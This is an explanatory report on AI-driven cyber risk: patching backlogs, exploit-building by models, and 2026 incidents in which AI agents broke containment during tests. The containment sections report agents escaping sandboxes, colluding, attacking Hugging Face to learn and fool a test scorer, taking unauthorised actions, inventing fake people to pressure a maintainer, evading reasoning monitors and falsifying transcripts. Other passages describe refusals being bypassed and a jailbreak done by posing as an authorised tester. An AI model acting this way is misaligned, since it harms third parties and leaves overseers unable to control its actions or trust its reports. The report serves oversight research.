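A competitor can also train a model on a better model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suspicion is right, releasing a closed model widely shortens the head start even if its filters stop every attacker, because competitors can train on its ordinary answers.

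Safeguards offer little further protection once an open model has caught up. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing the model, and the edited model could still do most of its normal work. Open models are also cheap to run. At list prices, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

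### How fast maintainers repair flaws

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that progress in software security was now limited by how quickly people could "verify, disclose, and patch" the flaws that models had found, and no longer by finding them. Anthropic's scans of open-source software give the fullest public record of those steps.

A Claude model produces a candidate, which may be anything from a crash to a suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request. The table combines figures from Anthropic's May report, a copy of its dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted, Garrity's (2026) August analysis *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Anthropic's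 (2026) dashboard as updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,600 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 421 | 629 |

In late August, around when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had patched fewer than one in 60 of the candidates. In November the proportion of candidates patched was about the same, and maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

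These totals have several weaknesses. Some maintainers patch flaws without telling anyone, so Anthropic probably misses some repairs. Many reports are recent, and many concern minor flaws that a busy maintainer can reasonably leave for later. The 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly may include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

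Maintainers patched a slightly larger share of serious flaws. In May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75. Another 827 had passed review and were waiting to be reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is less encouraging than it sounds because it excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

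Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, checked Anthropic's figures in late August and found them inconsistent. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger of individual findings showed 202. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real. That count includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, which are real but may not be worth a volunteer's time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined five findings from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability.

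If many of the candidates are minor or mistaken, the totals overstate the danger from unrepaired software. But people still have to read each report to find out, and open-source maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that control their own code have repaired it much faster. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

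Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this equally to a better model and to the methods its engineers had developed for directing many runs of the models and filtering out false findings. Mozilla also had paid staff who could drop other work. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings could get the same model and still be unable to do what Mozilla did.

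Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already publicly available. Anthropic says they moved quickly largely because they were fixing their own code and did not need to coordinate with volunteers. For many organisations, having the staff and authority to make repairs may matter more than access to the best model.

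### From a published patch to a protected user

Attackers have become much quicker to exploit flaws after a patch comes out. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that they took an average of five days in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Defenders were far slower, and Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of their critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws under active attack. Both figures predate AI models that can build exploits largely by themselves.

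Anthropic has since tested how well models can work backwards from a patch to an attack. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Each of these gave an ordinary user account full control. This work used to require scarce experts, which gave some protection to people who were slow to update.

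An open model can now do similar work. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public changes to its code since its release. The model looked for security fixes that users had not yet received and tried to turn them into an attack. It succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October, for roughly $1,000 per release. Just opening a malicious web page could have let an attacker steal files from a user's computer.

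GLM 5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack on Firefox, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Each attack also needed a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, and the model found the same previously undisclosed one every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after hearing from Epoch. The same method failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 trying.

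That result is only limited reassurance for Chrome's users. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw, along with another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Anthropic's researchers had told the model which flaws to use, whereas Epoch's model had to pick out the useful fixes itself.

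Mozilla responded by changing how it publishes fixes. According to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla wants to stagger some fixes so that those for the browser's page-handling code and those for its sandbox are not both visible while most users are still waiting for the update. An attacker who works out the first flaw would then have fewer clues to the second. Mozilla already withholds some of the tests that accompany a fix, because they can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

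This kind of change requires few resources and does not depend on any AI developer's release date. But it helps most with software that updates itself, as Firefox usually does. A factory controller that an engineer must update by hand may stay exposed for years.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how repair speed and the length of the head start interact. It is illustrative. Suppose that defenders patch half of the remaining known flaws every *h* days. After a head start of *L* days, the share of flaws still unpatched is

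2^(−*L*/*h*)

The table uses head starts of 120 and 210 days, roughly the four and seven months that AISI measured.

| Time to patch half the remaining flaws (*h*) | Left after 120 days | Left after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | 9% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% |

For a slow defender with a short head start, three more months would reduce the share of vulnerabilities left unpatched from 63% to 45%. Patching three times as fast would reduce it to 25%. A developer may therefore help such a defender more by paying for engineers to write and test patches than by delaying a public release by three months.

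The Glasswing figures give a rough estimate of *h* for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, maintainers patched 532 flaws from a backlog that averaged about 3,000. At that daily rate, they would need about 640 days to patch half of any group of reports, and 88% would remain unpatched after 120 days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic misses some repairs. But even if maintainers had patched three times as many flaws as Anthropic counted, *h* would still be about 175 days, close to the slower row of the table.

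The formula leaves out new flaws. Programmers keep writing faulty code, and better models find old mistakes that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's list of candidates grew by almost 15,000 between May and November, so defenders can repair flaws steadily and still see their backlog grow.

The formula also treats every flaw as equally dangerous, although attackers will never find or use many of them. This makes the remaining share look worse than it is. But the formula also counts a flaw as repaired once a patch exists, even though some systems never receive updates. For those systems, the true remaining share stays at 100% however long the head start lasts.

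Defenders have better odds when an attack requires two flaws at once. If each flaw independently has a 25% chance of remaining open, both remain open about 6% of the time. If each has a 63% chance, both remain open about 40% of the time. This is one reason browsers have sandboxes, which attackers usually need a second flaw to escape. But an attacker with a long list of flaws can try another pair.

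### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Security researchers debated whether to look for software flaws long before AI could find them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla pointed out that publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers while many users are still exposed to it. Finding a flaw is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would probably have discovered it anyway, or if the software has so few flaws that removing some makes it noticeably safer. Rescorla studied public vulnerability records and found no clear sign that the number of remaining flaws was falling.

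*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, traced vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each one. About 62% were already in the earliest version studied, and people reported these old flaws less often as time went on. That suggests careful maintainers can gradually reduce the number of flaws left in stable code. But the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found suggests that reports may have slowed partly because people had found all the flaws they knew how to find.

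Researchers have also disagreed about how often two parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of bugs in browsers and other software and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

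The difference can decide whether a repair does more good than harm. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers turn a patch into an exploit half the time and reach the 20% of users who have not yet updated. Publishing the patch then exposes 10% of users on average. If attackers had a 6% chance of finding the flaw themselves within the year, and would then reach every user, withholding the patch would expose an average of 6% that year. At a 20% chance, publishing is better. Even at 6% a year, publishing is better by the second year, because the risk of discovery accumulates.

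People probably find the same flaws more often now that many of them search the same popular software with similar AI models. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, and Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. OpenAI's Linux search with GPT-6 Cyber also seems to have found many flaws that others already knew about. The other discoverers in these cases were mostly defenders, and nobody has published data on how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders.

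Rescorla's objection is much weaker if attackers' models find the same flaws. An unrepaired flaw would not stay hidden for long, so repairing it would nearly always be right. But the thousands of flaws waiting for review or a patch would not stay hidden either, so a developer that finds flaws much faster than anyone can repair them gains little from finding more.

### Who gains more

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo and colleagues explain why attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same skills. An attacker whose exploit fails can easily try again, but a defender who misses one attack may lose everything. Defenders also need reliable tools, while attackers can use tools that work only occasionally because they can try them on many targets.

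*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies a similar argument to organisations with old software, slow updates and few security staff. Many of them have been fairly safe because a skilled criminal's time was worth more than anything they had to steal. When a model does most of the work for a few dollars, a small clinic becomes worth attacking, and far more people can afford to try, even if the clinic is no easier to break into than before.

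*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that AI has so far helped both attackers and defenders but warns that more autonomous models could shift the balance towards attackers. In The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more.

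Mozilla makes the strongest case for the defenders. Attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw in code too large for anyone to check completely. If a model can cheaply find every kind of flaw that a human expert can, the software's maker can use it to find and fix them, and eventually few may be left. Mozilla says it has not yet seen a type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot.

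That argument fits Mozilla well because it has skilled staff, complete control of its code and a way to send updates to most of its users. Few hospitals have any of these. AI will probably make a well-maintained browser safer, but leave an organisation that runs ten-year-old software from a defunct supplier less safe. Total attacks across the economy could therefore fall while the weakest organisations suffer more of them.

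### Attacks by people who used AI

Attackers have already used AI against real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were running authorised tests, and they broke the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

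The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. It relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The campaign therefore showed how much labour AI could replace, but it was weak evidence that AI could defeat well-protected networks. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check its account.

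Criminals had already used similar methods. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker guessed weak passwords on devices whose login pages were open to the internet, and moved on from better-protected targets.

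Better patching would have done little to stop the firewall attacks, because the intruder did not exploit a flaw in the firewalls. A second login check would have blocked many of them. Anthropic's work on open-source software helps most against attackers who would otherwise use zero-days or recently patched flaws.

All three campaigns also took place before Mythos Preview existed, so they are weak evidence of what attackers can do with a model like GLM-5.3. Future attacks may be harder to detect. Anthropic could study the first two campaigns because the attackers used its servers, where it keeps records. An attacker who runs an open model on private machines leaves the developer no such records, and investigators may not be able to tell from the damage whether the attacker used AI. A fall in reported AI attacks could therefore just mean that attackers had switched to open models.

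### Data that would settle the matter

Better records could settle much of this dispute. For each serious flaw, researchers would need five dates: when a defender first found it, when the maintainer heard about it, when a patch came out, when half of the affected systems had installed the patch, and when someone first exploited it. Anthropic's ledger already records some of these dates. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, so outsiders can later check that it did not change its account. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November.

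As Anthropic reveals those findings, researchers could compare them with records of real attacks. If attackers rarely exploited the flaws in the ledger before most users had updated, the head start was long enough, at least for the software that Anthropic scanned. If they often did, the selected defenders needed more time or more help with repairs. The comparison would be fairer if it also included similar software that nobody had scanned.

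To measure how often models find the same flaws, researchers could give GLM-5.3 the code of several projects from before Mythos Preview's findings led to repairs, block its access to later information, and count how many of the same flaws it found. If it found most of them, holding a model back would do little to keep flaws secret once open models catch up. The case for delay would be stronger if it found only a few, because attackers using the open model would still miss many of the flaws that the closed one could find.

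The most useful missing figures are how long small organisations take to install updates. Repair times for browsers and cloud services are already fairly easy to measure, but few hospitals, schools or water companies publish theirs. Insurers and government agencies could collect those times along with the cause of each break-in. They would then know how many organisations had installed the repairs by the time an open model could exploit the flaws.

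## Whether developers can keep these models contained and within scope

A head start helps defenders only if the model keeps to the systems they point it at. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into organisations that had no part in the testing. The models went outside their authorised scope while trying to complete tasks set by trusted staff, and nobody was misusing them. The identity checks in the access programmes can't prevent this, because a model can exceed its scope for an honest user as easily as for a criminal.

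*Containment* means the technical and organisational measures that keep a model's actions within the systems it is allowed to access. The table lists the main containment failures in the order they became public. Its sources are OpenAI's notices, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Made public | Models | What they reached | What the organisations acknowledged |
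|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | An OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's live systems and OpenAI's own research servers | OpenAI staff had seen early signs in May |
| Late July | Anthropic's Claude models | The systems of three organisations | A setup error had left a test environment open to the internet |
| 4 August | An OpenAI model, in tests by Irregular | A real website | A setup error had connected the test to the internet |
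| Early August | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by AISI | An open-source project and real people | AISI had allowed internet access without saying how agents could use it |
| September | An OpenAI agent | Public and non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The Australian prime minister confirmed the break-in |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the test of turning vulnerabilities into exploits, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full skill. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access.

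OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a service that many of these computers shared. The agents also used the service to exchange messages, although each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

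According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) also found that they accessed accounts on four other online services with login details already exposed on the internet. An alert led OpenAI to investigate only after agents gained administrator access to a group of its own research computers on 19 July. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its side and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

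The agents were trying to pass a test that was partly impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already had the correct answer but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

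Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One stopped because it doubted that Hugging Face was in scope, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI's most damaging admissions concern the weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or its importance.

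### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

The website case involved much less skill. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real domain. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then operated the site with login details it had found. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. It also reported related incidents in the same test environment involving other labs, which OpenAI's notice does not name.

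The three breaches by Anthropic's models had a similar cause. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

A model that mistakes a real website for a simulated one may be staying within its scope as it understands it. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the models will knowingly break rules, but much better evidence that testers misconfigure their networks and that a capable model can turn such a mistake into a break-in before anyone notices.

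### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

The most serious was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which tampers with software that other people will install. An agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI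 found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity.

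AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and listed several systems they could not, but did not say how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of scope. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the information they needed.

AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had no monitoring designed for tests in progress. A general security alert revealed the activity, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

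### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's later test used a simulation in which models could attempt supply-chain attacks without touching any live system. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's release, with its cyber filters off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra's methods included creating fake identities and using fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

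These percentages count only runs in which a model finished an attack, so a less capable model could try just as often and have a lower percentage. But AISI also found that Astra took unsanctioned steps towards such attacks more often than the older models, so greater skill does not explain the whole difference.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore not a reliable safeguard unless someone is there who can refuse.

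The results may not apply to real systems, because Astra could have detected signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently. AISI concluded only that such an attack was "possible" outside a simulation.

OpenAI appears to have reached the opposite conclusion in its *Safety overview* (2026), which says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

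Both findings can be true, because an attack would do little to help a model with most coding tasks, while AISI chose a situation in which earlier models had misbehaved. Astra may misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be more dangerous when an attack would help it finish a task. Security work probably resembles AISI's test more than OpenAI's, because the agent already has attack tools and is looking for a way into a system.

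Even at OpenAI's lower rate of one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks, a company that gave Astra 1,000 similar tasks a week would expect one about every 11 days. Someone would have to investigate each flag, though it would not necessarily mean an attack.

### What mature containment consists of

There seems to be no recognised scale for grading how well a developer contains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) comes closest, but its five security levels describe how well a developer protects model weights from theft. AISI has guidelines on sandboxing, and Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely. In August OpenAI was still planning to bring testers and other labs together to agree on shared practices. In October AISI published an update on its test environment that covered the changes it had made and "the work that remains".

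The 2026 cases suggest that a mature system would need isolated test networks, a clear scope, limited credentials, monitoring, the power to stop a run, timely disclosure and outside checks.

Isolation has to cover every service an agent can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but a service they shared did. OpenAI removed that service from the affected environment and now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, so that one failure should not let an agent out. It is also developing tools that use its own models to search for gaps. AISI ran its later Zero Energy tests with internet access turned off, according to Mathur, though a setup error affected those tests too.

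Stricter isolation may make an agent appear weaker than the same model would be in an attacker's hands, because the agent can't download tools. AISI is therefore building finer network controls that should let agents get the tools they need without reaching anyone else's systems. Internet access now needs a specific justification in each test.

A clear scope defines what the agent may touch and who can change those limits. Under the rewritten instructions in the Astra simulation, completed attacks were rare but still occurred, so testers cannot rely on wording alone. AISI now also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI is training agents to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

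OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay in scope. Johnson reports that the training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions about which parts of a customer's systems to leave alone. OpenAI says the model kept to its limits better in internal tests, but Johnson gives no figure for the improvement. A good score on a simulation of one past incident would be limited evidence. AISI points out that testers also need to find kinds of failure no earlier model has shown, and considers how to do this an open question.

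Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what it can do if it gets out. Many of OpenAI's test environments had used the same login for the shared service, and the agents turned it into administrator access. OpenAI has stopped giving that login to new workloads. But agents also used login details that strangers had accidentally published. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Developers cannot prevent other people from exposing credentials, so limiting an agent's own credentials depends on the network controls also working.

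OpenAI's clearest missed opportunity was monitoring. The company already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working, but had not applied them to these cyber tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

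OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. For Astra, it also monitors all tool use by outside customers. AISI is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

These monitors may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Records of an agent's actions are not completely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A developer therefore needs logs that the agent cannot alter, as well as the agent's own account of its work.

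Someone also has to be willing to stop a test. OpenAI's staff had the information they needed to do so on 27 June but let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack lasted for days, but a faster agent could do a lot of damage in half an hour. OpenAI is working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

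Stopping a model completely can take longer than stopping one run. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. A developer needs to know where every copy of a model is running before it can promise to switch the model off.

Prompt disclosure lets affected organisations change passwords and look for damage. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. AISI detected its incident on 28 July, informed OpenAI on 3 August, and told GitHub, where much of the activity had taken place, before publishing its report. OpenAI has since promised to set clearer rules with its testing partners about when they must notify each other.

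Outside checks are the least developed safeguard. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to a short period in July. Wijk and colleagues say the official scope began on 26 June, but almost every transcript they examined dated from 7 July or later. They did not assess the warnings in May, the later break-in at OpenAI or the planned repairs.

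OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say the text notes any important removal. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced their drafting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants in future. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A company that can refuse any of this still has much control over the result.

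### Test errors or deployment ahead of containment

These incidents can be read as test errors that early use exposed while they were still fairly easy to correct. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) says AISI accidentally attacked others while testing models with their safety filters turned off. AISI agrees that its choices helped cause the behaviour, and says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

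OpenAI's strongest evidence for this reading is an experiment it ran after the incident. Adding the instructions and software that normally surround its models could reduce their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The experiment was preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own models, but an effect that large would make ordinary customers much safer than the July tests suggest.

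Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face detected and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

The other reading is that developers were using these models before they could contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warning signs and did not act on them. The company had suitable monitors but did not use them in its riskiest tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

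Events after the first repairs give this reading some support. Another OpenAI research model reached the internet in September, and agents found more ways out during the pause that followed. The Medicare break-in would be further evidence if it happened after OpenAI tightened its controls in August, but Help Net Security gives only the date of the prime minister's confirmation, not of the break-in.

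The test-error explanation fits the Irregular case well but the Hugging Face case poorly, because a faulty test does not fully explain why a company would see a problem in May and let it continue into July. These incidents also show little benefit from releasing models early, since testers working inside or for the developers exposed most of the faults. They support testing a model early under strong containment, which a developer can do without selling it.

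The reassurance about normal safeguards also applies least to defenders with special access, because Daybreak Red and Anthropic's upper tiers have fewer filters and so bring their users closer to the conditions of the July tests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* quotes OpenAI's warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". OpenAI advises these users to isolate the model from sensitive production systems, monitor what it does and specify which systems and actions they have authorised. OpenAI did not manage this itself in July, and a small security firm may find it harder than OpenAI does.

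### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful figure would be how often models act outside their scope when approved defenders use them. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the number of agent runs in each access tier, the number of serious out-of-scope actions, and how many of those actions the monitors stopped. Incident counts are of little use without the number of runs, because ten incidents in a thousand runs would warrant a very different response from ten in ten million.

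Small tests cannot show that serious failures are rare. If a model stays within scope in all of *n* independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The runs would also have to resemble real security work, with agents unable to influence one another.

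The effect of scope training is easier to measure. Outside testers could run GPT-6 Cyber and a version without that training through the same new situations, including some nothing like the Hugging Face incident. If the trained version stayed in scope far more often in all of them, OpenAI would have corrected a general fault. If it did better only in situations like the one it was trained on, customers would still have to rely mainly on isolation and monitoring.

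Developers should also report when each out-of-scope action took place, when someone first noticed it and when it stopped, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face. If most newly reported cases predated August, the repairs would probably be working. If cases kept occurring after that, especially through failures that developers thought they had fixed, it would show that the controls still had not caught up with the models.

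AISI is also checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour that went unnoticed. If other testers did the same and found few cases, the summer's incidents would look more like a short run of mistakes caught quickly. If they found many more, it would mean that alerts and outside victims had revealed only a small part of what the models were doing.

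## Whether risk thresholds can set the timing of release

The large AI developers have promised in writing to add protections once a model reaches a certain level of skill. In principle, these promises could also determine when to release a cyber-capable model. A developer would freely release models below that level and hold back models above it until the protections worked. OpenAI applied its version of this rule to GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, but the rule seems to have affected how the company released the model more than when.

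### Capability, risk and understanding

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured skill, such as the ability to build zero-day exploits without human help, at which a developer must add protection. A *risk threshold* is a limit on expected harm, which depends on how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A *risk-understanding threshold* is a stated standard of evidence that a developer must meet before widening access, covering how people could misuse the model and how it might misbehave unprompted.

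A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that can build zero-day exploits is above the capability threshold however it is deployed, but the expected harm may be small if only twenty engineers at Apple can use it. A developer that tests a model for a week and then estimates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster has met a strict risk threshold on paper, but a week of testing is too little evidence to support that estimate.

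Most developers use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, explains that capability is a better guide to danger than training compute and is easier to measure than expected harm. Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, relies on compute thresholds. Developers ultimately want to limit expected harm, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

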